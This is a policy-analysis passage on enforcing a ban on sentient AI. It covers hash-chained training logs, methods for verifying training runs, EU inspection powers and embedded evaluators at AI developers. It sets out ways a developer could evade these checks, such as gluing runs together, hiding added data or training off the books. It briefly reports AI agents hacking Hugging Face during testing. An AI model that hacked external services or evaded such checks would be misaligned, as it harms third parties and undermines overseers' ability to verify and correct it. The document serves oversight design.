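Like the IAEA's seals, a lodged hash makes tampering visible but doesn't prevent it. The developer can still rewrite its newest entries undetected until the next hash goes out. If it lodged a hash every midnight, an engineer who started a forbidden run at 1 a.m. would have 23 hours to remove it from the log. Lodging a hash every hour would cut that to an hour at most. The software should lodge hashes automatically, and the developer should have to explain any that don't arrive.

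Lodging also gives records a reliable date, which a company's own clock may not. *Qinhuangdao Zizhu Pharmaceutical, Co* (2017) is a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a Chinese drug company. According to Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter*, which quotes the FDA's findings, analysts set back the clocks on their laboratory instruments and repeated tests. The first results had been overwritten or deleted by the time inspectors came. If the instruments had lodged a hash of each result straight away, the repeats would have had no matching hash lodged on the date they showed.

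A hash lodged with the regulator shows only that a record existed by a certain time. To show that a record wasn't created earlier, the regulator could reply to each hash with a random number, which the developer's software would have to include in the next entry. Nobody could then have completed that entry before the number arrived.

### Proving one entry among a million

Checking an old entry in a hash chain takes a lot of work. The inspector has to recalculate every hash from that entry to the next lodged hash, and needs to see all the entries in between, including confidential ones unrelated to the inspection.

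A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, called the root. The developer lodges only the root. For four entries A, B, C and D, it is:

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

Here a, b, c and d are the hashes of the entries. To prove that B is in the log, the developer shows the inspector B, the hash a, and the combined hash of c and d. The inspector hashes B to get b, combines b with a, combines the result with the combined hash of c and d, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

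The developer supplies two hashes for this proof, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The inspector doesn't have to see any of the other entries.

The web already uses hash trees on a large scale. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. A company that issues certificates might give one to the wrong person by mistake or after a break-in. Certificate Transparency uses hash trees to keep public logs of issued certificates, so a bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

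These logs are hash trees, so an operator can prove efficiently that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the internet's main standards body, also describes signed timestamps, which work as receipts. Anyone who has seen a log's timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. If the operator can't provide it, that is evidence the log isn't working properly.

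An AI developer's software could give a similar receipt to each engineer who starts a training run. If one of them later became a whistleblower, the regulator could take the receipt to the developer and ask for proof that the run was in the log.

### Showing different logs to different people

A dishonest developer that sends its log hashes to regulators in two countries could keep two logs. It could send the hash 871 to the country that allows large runs and the hash 315 to the country that bans them, then extend each chain separately. Each regulator would see a consistent log, and they would discover the deception only if they compared hashes.

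Independent witnesses can make this comparison routine. A witness is an organisation that stores the last root it saw, checks that the new log only adds entries to the old one, and then signs the new root. The regulators would accept a root only if enough witnesses had signed it. With five witnesses and a minimum of three signatures, two conflicting logs would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If the minimum were four, at least three witnesses would have to sign both, but the developer could not lodge anything whenever two witnesses were offline.

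Witnesses handle only hashes, so universities or even rival developers could serve as witnesses without learning trade secrets. Witnesses would also protect an honest developer from a regulator that lost or altered its copy of a hash. Internet engineers have proposed a new type of website certificate that would include such signatures from outside parties.

### Write-once storage in finance

Financial regulators tried to make electronic records unchangeable long before anyone proposed regulating AI training. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 governs how brokers must preserve their records. From 1997, it required brokers that stored records electronically to use a format that could be written once and read many times, like a recordable CD.

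In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative to write-once storage. Brokers may now use ordinary storage if their system keeps an audit trail that can re-create the original of any record that someone alters, overwrites or erases. The agency's chair argued in the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* that it was time to stop relying on write-once storage alone. The law firm Davis Polk (2022) noted that brokers had long seen little benefit in write-once records. The amendments took effect in January 2023, and firms had to comply by May, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Electronic Recordkeeping Rules*.

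| Method | When someone tries to change a record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage blocks the change | Someone can still destroy the disc |
| Audit trail under the 2022 rule | The system allows the change but can restore the original | An administrator might switch off the trail |
| Hash chain with outside lodging | The change goes through but no longer matches the lodged hash | Nobody can recover the original from its hash |

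An AI developer could combine these methods by using write-once storage for the few checkpoints that a regulator selects at random and lodging hashes of everything else. Some cloud companies offer a write-once setting that even the customer's administrators can't remove before a chosen date.

The finance rule's audit-trail requirement covers only the final records that brokers must keep, not drafts, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). For example, it covers the daily record of trades but not each version of that record as trades come in. A developer could argue that an intermediate checkpoint is a draft of the finished model, so a sentience law would have to cover intermediate checkpoints explicitly.

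The older finance rules also required brokers to employ an outside party that could download their records and had promised to give regulators access. A similar party could help AI inspectors if a developer's staff refused to cooperate.

### Deleted test results in drug laboratories

The FDA has required audit trails since 1997. Under Part 11 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, software that holds required electronic records must automatically log when an operator creates, changes or deletes one. A change must not hide the record's earlier contents.

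Audit trails exposed deleted tests at Chongqing Pharma Research Institute, a Chinese maker of drug ingredients that FDA inspectors visited for four days in May 2016. Its laboratory used liquid chromatography, which separates a mixture so analysts can measure its contents. Before testing a batch, analysts inject a standard sample several times to check that the machine gives consistent readings.

FDA's warning letter *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd* (2017) describes a laboratory whose procedure called for six injections. On 5 January 2016 analysts made seven, and the audit trail showed that someone had permanently deleted the last one from the instrument's computer. An analyst told the inspectors that it was normal practice to make extra injections and delete any undesirable result. Chemjobber (2017) reproduces the passage in *Warning Letter of the Week*, and Mezher (2017), in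 *FDA Warns China API Manufacturer for Data Integrity Violations*, says the deletions were habitual.

The audit trail showed that a seventh result had existed, but the inspectors needed the analyst's explanation to learn why it was missing. AI inspectors who found a gap in a series of checkpoints would similarly need an explanation from an engineer, who might be less candid than the analyst was.

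An audit trail can also show how widely records have been deleted or altered. At USV, an Indian drugmaker, FDA inspectors identified six deleted records. The company then searched the audit trails of two instruments used in sterility testing and found 25 deleted results in total (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Warns Two Drugmakers in China and India for Data Integrity Violations*). *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that at Interpharm Praha, a Czech company, more than 5,000 of about 9,000 audit trail entries recorded deletions, manual adjustments of results and similar actions. Staff manipulated the data despite the trail, perhaps because they didn't expect anyone to read it.

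Staff can also delete audit trails or switch them off. Ofni Systems, a software company, quotes the FDA's 2017 warning letter to another Chinese ingredient maker, *Jinan Jinda Pharmaceutical Chemistry Co., Ltd*, in which the FDA found that an analyst had deleted an instrument's audit trails covering more than seven months. Two quality-control managers had administrator rights that let them switch trails off. Clinical Pathways' *FDA Warning Letter to Sponsor* (2025) describes a clinical trial, criticised by the FDA in November 2024, in which important patient assessments had been deleted along with their audit trails. Storing hashes outside the companies would not have saved any of these trails, but it would have shown that they had existed.

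Inspectors sometimes find tests in a laboratory's records that don't appear in the audit trail. FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) describes an Illinois drugmaker where one instrument's audit trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, although the laboratory's records showed drug tests on that instrument during that time. Staff might have invented the tests, or the software might have failed to record them. An analyst said the system often crashed. Inspectors could rule out a software failure more easily if the instrument sent an outsider a signal every few minutes to show that its audit trail was still running.

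Without an audit trail, inspectors may learn that a file is missing only if they happened to see it before it was deleted. On the first morning of a 2024 inspection at Global Calcium, an Indian ingredient maker, inspectors noticed production spreadsheets on an office computer. When they returned the next day to read them, the files were gone, and nobody could recover them during the inspection. The company said staff had deleted them to "avoid unwanted conversation" with the inspectors, according to FDA's *Global Calcium Pvt. Limited* (2025).

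### Lodging hashes during a training run

Before training, an AI developer could hash the code version, the settings and a list of the data files. During the run, its software would hash each new checkpoint and the latest log entries. Every hour, the software would combine the new hashes in a tree and file the root with the regulator.

The regulator would receive 24 short strings a day and could learn almost nothing from them. At an inspection, the developer would hand over the files, and inspectors would recalculate the hashes and compare them with the roots.

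The developer would need to protect entries that someone could guess. If an entry contained only the number of chips in use, the regulator could hash every number from 0 to 10,000 until one matched the recorded hash. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and storing that number with the entry. Checkpoints don't need this, because nobody could guess a trillion weights.

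Hashing needn't slow training much. If 1,000 computers each hashed a 14-gigabyte share of a full checkpoint at two gigabytes a second, they would finish in seven seconds, while one computer would need about two hours. A hash tree could then combine the results.

Git, the most widely used software for tracking versions of code, already uses a similar chain. It identifies each version by a hash that also covers the previous version. The owner of a Git repository can still rewrite its history, so the developer would have to lodge the latest identifier too.

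Lodged hashes would let the regulator know which checkpoints had existed, much as patients know about their embryos. If the developer lodged a checkpoint's hash at 3 p.m. on 12 March and later deleted the checkpoint, it couldn't claim that the file had never existed. If the law let developers delete some checkpoints, the log would also have to record each deletion and the reason for it.

Lodging hashes would also make it harder to cheat when a regulator chooses at random which checkpoints a developer must keep. If the developer had to lodge each checkpoint's hash before the regulator chose, it couldn't replace an incriminating file after learning of the choice. It could still lodge the hash of a harmless file from the start, so inspectors would need a way to test whether the recorded training really happened.

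### Early methods for checking recorded training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking whether large training runs follow rules. Software built into each AI chip would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy where inspectors could find it. A large model's weights are spread over many chips, so each copy would contain only a fragment of them.

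The developer would keep what Shavit calls a training transcript (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints) and would at first give inspectors only its hashes. To check the transcript, the developer would load the real files onto computers that both sides trusted and that had no outside network connection. These computers would re-run parts of the training to see whether it led to the saved fragment. Inspectors would learn whether the run had broken the rules without seeing the raw data.

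Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine for a 90% chance of finding evidence of a run within 30 days. The figures below assume that the developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, that each chip saves a fragment about once every ten days, and that the run uses at least twice the computing shown.

| Computing threshold, in operations | Chips inspected per year |
|---|---|
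| 3.1 × 10²³ (about the size of GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (about the size of PaLM) | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips for longer. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor ten million chips worldwide for runs of around 10²⁵ operations, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But if a sentient model needed only as much computing as GPT-3, a 2020 AI model, inspectors would have to examine almost a quarter of the developer's chips every year.

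Shavit described a design without testing it, and left open how to prove that a transcript was genuine. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud worked on part of that problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), experimenting on small language models, mainly a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

The first tool fixes the order of the training data. The developer hashes every item in its dataset and uses the combined hashes to generate a random number, the seed, which determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the data. If the developer later removed or changed a single item in its declared dataset, the seed and the whole order would change, and the declared order would no longer match the checkpoints.

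To check for a match, Choi and colleagues used the fact that a model temporarily memorises the text it has just trained on. They measured how much better a checkpoint predicted a piece of training text than similar text that the model hadn't trained on. On average, this advantage was greatest at the checkpoint saved immediately after the model trained on the text, and then faded. Inspectors can therefore test whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that the developer says came just before it. Testing 1% of the data took 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

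The checks detected a "glued" history, in which the researchers joined the first part of one run to the later part of another, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. The researchers also tried to hide the join by inventing intermediate checkpoints whose weights were averages of the two runs, but these failed the memorization test too.

The memory test can't detect extra data that the developer never mentions, because inspectors don't know what to test for. When the researchers secretly added data to one stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and re-running that stretch confirmed the addition. A developer could still escape detection by adding a modest amount of data in only a few places. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions, because nobody can list the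 data in advance.

### Newer methods since 2025

Later work has reduced the resources needed to combine hashes with re-running. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientists' training runs, divides a run into short segments and has the scientist lodge the root of a hash tree after each pass through the data. It then selects segments to check using a random number generated after the root is lodged. The scientist keeps those segments and can delete the rest, which avoids storing every checkpoint. *OVIG* (2026) likewise requires a company that trains models for others to lodge its hashes before it learns which intervals an auditor will examine.

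Spot checks work well against widespread fraud. If 50 of 1,000 segments were false and inspectors re-ran 60 at random, they would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one false segment. If only one were false, the chance would be 6%. A sentience law would need more than spot checks if a developer could add the forbidden feature in a few minutes of training.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) use software to record every update to the weights, not just occasional checkpoints. After each update, the software calculates a compact fingerprint of the weights and adds the fingerprint and a hash of the data used to a signed hash chain. It replays about 1% of the updates to check them. They tested models with up to 2 billion parameters. In their largest test, the software made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

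Their system detected added data more reliably than Choi and colleagues' method, and found nearly all tampering large enough to meaningfully affect the model. Like other spot checks, random replay is likely to miss a small number of false updates. If each update has a 1% chance of replay, the chance of checking at least one false update is 95% when there are 300 of them, but only about 10% when there are ten.

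Liu and Sharma's practical version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume the developer can't forge or alter it. That may be reasonable for a university team submitting a paper, but a large AI company with a model to hide would have much more money and skill to break the program with. The largest model they tested was also 500 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

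A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust such a program, because the developer could prove mathematically, without revealing the data or weights, that it had carried out the training. Liu and Sharma cite a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each update of a trillion-parameter model would take about a day.

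Someone other than the developer could also keep the records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform where engineers submit their model and data. The platform runs the training and signs hashes of the results. The current version handles only fairly simple tasks with tables and images. Chips that log the model weights they hold would be harder to introduce. Scher and Thiergart rate their feasibility as medium and estimate that they are one to five years away.

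### False entries and unrecorded runs

A hash trail can prove that nobody has changed an entry since the developer lodged its hash, but not that the entry was true. If an engineer describes a forbidden experiment as work on a translation system, the trail preserves that false description. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a hash chain to record training but does not try to prove that each training step was correct. Re-running the training can show whether the recorded data and code produced the recorded weights. Inspectors would still have to examine the model and question the staff to find out what the experiment was for.

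A developer could also leave a run out of the records. A gap in the run numbers would reveal a deleted entry, but a run started outside the normal software would never get a number. Shavit suggested that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but acknowledged that this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained other models in secret.

In finance, missing entries are easier to find because every trade has a buyer and a seller. If a broker omits a trade from its records, the other side probably still has a record of it. A training run has no counterparty, so AI inspectors would need records from the organisations that supply the resources it uses.

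Electricity records could expose the change in the four-day log. If each busy chip drew about one kilowatt more than an idle one, including cooling, running 960 chips instead of 200 on Tuesday would use an extra 18 megawatt-hours. The electricity company's meter would show this, though not what the chips were doing. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bills could provide a similar check.

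These comparisons work only for data centres that inspectors know about. To find the others, Shavit proposed a register of who owns each AI chip. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips, so governments could count chips as they left the factory and track them to their buyers. Inspectors would then choose chips from the register at random and ask to see them. A developer that had moved 500 chips to a secret site would have trouble presenting those selected, and each chip it did present would carry its own log of saved weights.

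The register would miss many older chips. Hundreds of thousands had already been sold by 2023, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to find many of them or add the necessary security features. If a developer trained a small forbidden model on such chips and paid for the electricity through another company, the regulator might have neither a log of the training nor an outside record showing that the log was missing.

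## Scheduled visits, surprise visits and permanent inspectors at AI developers

During 2026, outside evaluators worked on site at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the European Commission gained the power to order a developer to provide access to its models. These arrangements show how much access a developer can give outsiders, which an inspectorate for sentient AI would need to know, although both give the developer plenty of warning and neither concerns sentience.

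### Access by appointment in the EU

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to tell whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also investigate risks that the most advanced models pose across the EU, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

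*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, among other things. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it. Their access can match that of the developer's employees, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder them. For digital evidence, this goes further than the HFEA's power to demand records, which covers only those a clinic must keep by law.

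An evaluation under the European Commission's *Article 92* is still an announced inspection. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and the reasons for it, and set a deadline for the developer to provide access. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, a body of national representatives, before an evaluation. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its testing and safeguards before requesting access.

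The rules don't fix the length of the period. If the Commission allowed ten working days and notified the developer on a Friday, the period would start on Monday and last two weeks, which is ample time to copy a model elsewhere and delete the original. The developer could also ask for an extension, although the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

Advance notice probably does little harm when the model is already on sale. A company can't easily remove a model while customers are using it, and notice gives it time to arrange the accounts, computers and somebody to explain the system that evaluators need. But a forbidden model might have no customers, and a developer could delete it the day it received notice.

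The Commission can also require the developer to disable any logging of the Commission's access. A developer that could read the evaluators' queries would learn what they suspected and might remove the evidence before they reached it. However, this leaves the kind of gap in the logs that inspectors elsewhere treat as suspicious. If a checkpoint vanished during the evaluation, the developer could blame the evaluators, who would have no record showing that they did not delete it.

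The regulation allows the Commission to disable logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission could therefore leave the log of deletions running and hide only the queries. It could also keep its own log of what its evaluators did and file hashes of that log with a court, which would settle the dispute without showing the developer anything.

The Commission can fine a developer for up to five years after the conduct ended. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a normal maximum of ten. The Commission could therefore still fine a developer after much of the evidence is gone, such as sign-in logs that a company keeps for only 30 days.

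### Surprise visits under product law

EU product-safety law allows surprise visits, and since August 2026 these have extended to some AI. The market surveillance regulation lets authorities carry out "unannounced on-site inspections" and enter any premises a company uses for its business (EUR-Lex, 2024). They can also buy a product under a false identity and take it apart. An AI inspector could similarly open an ordinary customer account and test a public model, so the developer would have no visit to prepare for.

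The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act gave the AI Office these powers, which apply from 2 August according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Commission's *Article 75* lists the AI systems they cover. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises any system built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, such as a chatbot that runs on the company's own model. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. X's chatbot Grok appears to fall into both categories.

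The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, let officials enter business premises, copy data on any medium, question staff, and seal rooms and records while the inspection lasts. If the company resists, the national authorities must help, with police if necessary. In countries where a search needs a court's permission, the AI Office can apply for it as a precaution. The court may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach, but it can't demand the case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary.

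Two procedural rules could warn a company before an inspection. The AI Office must notify a company when it opens a formal investigation, though it may use its inspection powers before then. The market surveillance regulation also gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority adopts a "measure, decision or order" against it, unless the matter is too urgent. A court would probably not apply this rule to inspections, because it would make unannounced ones impossible. But an instruction to retain data looks much like an order, and a company could easily delete the data within ten working days, so the AI Office would have to argue that the matter was urgent.

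If a national regulator suspects a company that the AI Office supervises, the regulator has to ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office may take up to four months to say whether it will. Companies only have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for six months, so by then they might be free to delete the logs in another two months.

The larger problem for a sentience ban is that market surveillance under product law would miss a model that never left the laboratory. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes this surveillance as checks on AI systems after they have reached the market. Officials may also enter only premises inside the EU. They might be able to open files stored in California from an office in Dublin, but a developer might resist at length, as Nuctech did over its mailboxes in China. A law against creating sentient AI would have to extend surprise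 visits to laboratories that have no products on the market.

### The first evaluators inside AI developers

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like its employees'. The first took place at Anthropic in March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person for three weeks to test part of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, which carry out tasks for staff with little supervision.

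The second followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six days on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

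OpenAI had asked for the review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the reviewers to events between 7 and 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. A regulator that suspected a breach would have to choose the dates itself, since evidence of planning is likely to be older than the breach.

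The reviewers also couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from datasets that OpenAI had compiled, and had to ask how it had compiled them and request fuller transcripts. The incident had produced so much material that the reviewers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI initially planned two days on site but agreed to more when the reviewers still had questions.

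Access has widened since then. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. A week later, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

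| Evaluators | Developer | People and time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 person, 3 weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | 3 people, 6 days | No queries to the model; no direct access to infrastructure data |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI, reported October 2026 | 2 people, 3 weeks | Internal monitoring only |
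| METR | Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 people, ongoing | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 people, 4 months | Access within an agreed scope |

Apollo's assessment comes closest to what a sentience inspector would need, because its team will look at models while OpenAI is training them. Charnock and colleagues note that some worrying behaviour appears midway through training and leaves no visible trace in the finished model. A developer could likewise add a forbidden feature in April and remove it in May, and only someone with access to intermediate checkpoints could test for it.

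These arrangements can also get around a problem that managed access can't solve, which is that an AI developer's trade secrets and the evidence are often the same files. Anthropic argues that evaluators can see information too sensitive to publish and then share their evidence and conclusions. An inspector could read source code on a company laptop and report only whether the code contains a forbidden design. The developer wouldn't have to hand over the code, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

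Trust in an inspection depends partly on who edits the report. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer redact narrowly defined sensitive information, while the evaluators keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues followed this approach at OpenAI and said that no redaction affected their conclusions except where noted. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which readers need to know to judge a report that inspectors found nothing.

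All five assessments needed the developer's consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September. Nobody can fine OpenAI for breaking that promise. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish. Such a clause might persuade a company to join a voluntary scheme, but under a legal ban it would let a developer that had broken the ban stop an inspection that was going badly.

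### When to send evaluators

Ad hoc reviews, held whenever the developer and the evaluators both want one, are the simplest to arrange. But Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may be keener on reviews when they expect good results. Periodic reviews, perhaps every three months, let evaluators check whether the developer fixed earlier problems, but they also give the developer time to select documents and influence how staff behave.

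Event-based reviews follow a trigger, such as a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities. They send scarce evaluators where the need is greatest, but many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the evaluators rely on it to report them. Under a sentience ban, the regulator could use outside records as triggers instead. For example, it could visit a data centre when the electricity meter showed heavy use but the developer's log showed idle chips.

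In the scheme Charnock and colleagues describe, an unannounced review would be a random spot check within an agreed period. They accept that it would let evaluators see more normal conditions and might encourage good behaviour all year, but they doubt it would be worth the trouble, for several reasons.

Developers need time to vet visitors, prepare laptops and arrange supervision, but most of this could be done months before a surprise visit. Countries approve individual IAEA inspectors in advance. An AI regulator could likewise keep a list of vetted inspectors, with laptops ready for them at each developer, without telling the developer when they will come.

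A surprise visit could also disrupt work, since staff would have to stop what they were doing and the developer might have to pause a large training run. Idling 10,000 chips for eight hours at $2 per chip-hour would cost $160,000, or about half a per cent of the cost of a 60-day run on those chips. That would be tolerable once or twice a year, but not every week. If inspectors could copy the checkpoints without stopping the run, the developer would avoid most of this cost.

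Charnock and colleagues add that developers are less likely to volunteer for surprise visits. This matters a great deal for the schemes they discuss, but a legislature could require developers to accept surprise visits.

Their remaining doubt is harder to answer. They think surprise may add little where the evidence is hard to manipulate anyway. The clearest case is a hash that the regulator already holds, which the developer couldn't change however much warning it had. Surprise may also add little where manipulation is very easy, because an engineer who can delete a checkpoint in seconds could do so with forty minutes' notice as easily as with two weeks'.

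Surprise is therefore most useful for evidence that takes hours or days to conceal. Over a weekend, a developer could get twenty researchers to agree on a false story, move 500 chips to another building, or search a year of messages for incriminating remarks, but it couldn't do any of these while an inspector waits in reception. Unannounced visits are worthwhile for this kind of evidence, even if they come too late to preserve the checkpoints.

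Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence to all four kinds of timing. Developers keep changing their models, their monitoring and what their agents are allowed to do, so the findings of a three-week review soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay don't have to relearn the systems each time, can look into an incident the same day, and can check whether a repair still works months later. Employees may also tell them over lunch about worries they have never raised with management. But staff may instead become guarded or move sensitive conversations to channels that the evaluators can't see.

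### Resident inspectors in other industries

Charnock and colleagues cite three industries in which American regulators already keep permanent inspectors. A meat plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

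The meat inspector has the strongest position, because the plant can't operate without one. A sentience law could copy this by requiring an inspector's approval before any training run above a certain size. The developer would then want the inspector to be there. But while a meat inspector can see a sick animal, an inspector at an AI developer would see only the name of a training job and an engineer's description of it. The approval would be meaningless unless the inspector had time to read the code.

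Two resident inspectors can see most of what matters at a nuclear power plant by walking round it, because the plant and its staff are in one place. An AI developer might have ten data centres and hundreds of engineers who work from home. Two inspectors at each data centre would mostly see rows of identical machines. They would learn more from one desk at headquarters, with an account that let them view every training job at every site.

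Bank examiners do the work most similar to inspecting AI developers, since their evidence is mostly in records and computer systems. Their regulator limits the cost by keeping a continuous presence only at the largest banks. An AI regulator that placed resident inspectors only at the largest developers could miss violations elsewhere, because nobody knows how large a model would have to be before it could be sentient. A small laboratory that deliberately tried to build a conscious system might be a more likely offender than a much larger company. The regulator would therefore need teams to visit small laboratories, and would select the laboratories by what they study as well as by how many chips they own.

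### The risk of capture

An inspector who spends years inside a company may begin to see problems as the company does, or may hope to work there. Regulators call this capture. Charnock and colleagues accept that long-term proximity could threaten evaluators' independence, and suggest that evaluators who are not embedded periodically review their findings.

Resident inspectors could lose much of their advantage if they gradually become less alert. Suppose a violation is visible for 60 days and a resident inspector has a 1% chance of noticing it each day. The inspector then has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, chance of noticing it at some point. If familiarity halves the daily chance to 0.5%, the total falls to 26%. Completely random visits averaging two a year, by inspectors who never miss anything, would do slightly better, at about 28%. Real visitors do miss things, so a somewhat less alert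 resident may still be worth having. But a resident who has stopped looking is worse than none, because the public will assume that somebody is watching.

AI developers could also offer inspectors far higher salaries than a public body pays. In American banking, certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar cooling-off period for AI evaluators, mainly to stop them from taking secrets to a competitor. To prevent capture, the rule would have to cover jobs at the inspected developer, as the banking rule does. A law should probably cover jobs at both competitors and the inspected developer, and set inspectors' pay high enough to make the wait tolerable.

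Few organisations have the skills for this work, and most gained them by working with developers. When the European Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must take account of any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible test of independence, but it counts against the evaluators who know the systems best. An inspectorate could avoid this problem by training its own staff, but that would take time.

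Rotating residents between developers would limit their friendships with staff, but it would also sacrifice some of the knowledge that makes residents useful. As another safeguard, the regulator could send a separate team without telling the developer or the resident. If that team found an undeclared training run that the resident had missed for two months, the regulator would have reason to doubt both the developer's declarations and the resident's monitoring.

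### A training run that ended three months ago

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 chips for three weeks to train a model with a forbidden design, and the run ends on 1 March. Researchers test the model for two weeks and then delete every checkpoint. On 1 June a former employee reports the run to the regulator.

The law in this example requires the developer to keep its training code and logs for two years but lets it delete checkpoints, as long as it logs the deletions. The regulator might send inspectors with two weeks' notice or without notice, or it might have had an inspector at the company since the previous year. In each case, the developer's software may or may not have sent the regulator an hourly hash of its logs, code and checkpoints.

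With two weeks' notice and no lodged hashes, the developer can edit the log to describe the forbidden run as work on a translation system. It could also train a real translation system before the inspectors came, because 1,500 chips running for 14 days supply about 504,000 chip-hours, the same amount the forbidden run used. It could then backdate the checkpoints to February, and they would pass a test that re-ran part of the training.

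The inspectors would need records from outside the developer, because otherwise they would have only a former employee's word against a tidy set of files. An electricity bill might show that the chips were busy in February, which also fits the translation story. It might also show that 1,500 chips were unusually busy in June, which would be harder to explain.

With lodged hashes, two weeks of warning would help the developer little. An edited log would no longer match the hashes from February, and the new checkpoints would have no February hashes. The inspectors could establish when the run took place, which account started it, how many checkpoints it saved and when somebody deleted them. They could also demand the exact version of the code the run used and check it for the forbidden design. If the developer couldn't produce the code, it would have broken the duty to keep it.

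They still couldn't examine the model. With the code and the data, they could repeat the training for about $1 million, but that would create a model the law forbids. The copy's hashes might also not match the original's, because chips working in parallel can round numbers slightly differently. A court might prefer to rely on the code.

If a training run ended in March and inspectors arrive unannounced in June, the developer has already had three months to prepare. Surprise achieves little if the developer invented the translation system and altered the logs in the spring. If it never expected anyone to talk, the logs may still be unaltered, and a researcher may have kept a copy of the weights on a portable drive. Inspectors could freeze the accounts and question the researchers separately before they had time to agree on a story.

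Without lodged hashes, the success of an unannounced visit therefore depends on how careless the developer has been. Inspectors could find nothing, or they could find a surviving copy of the model, which would be the best evidence.

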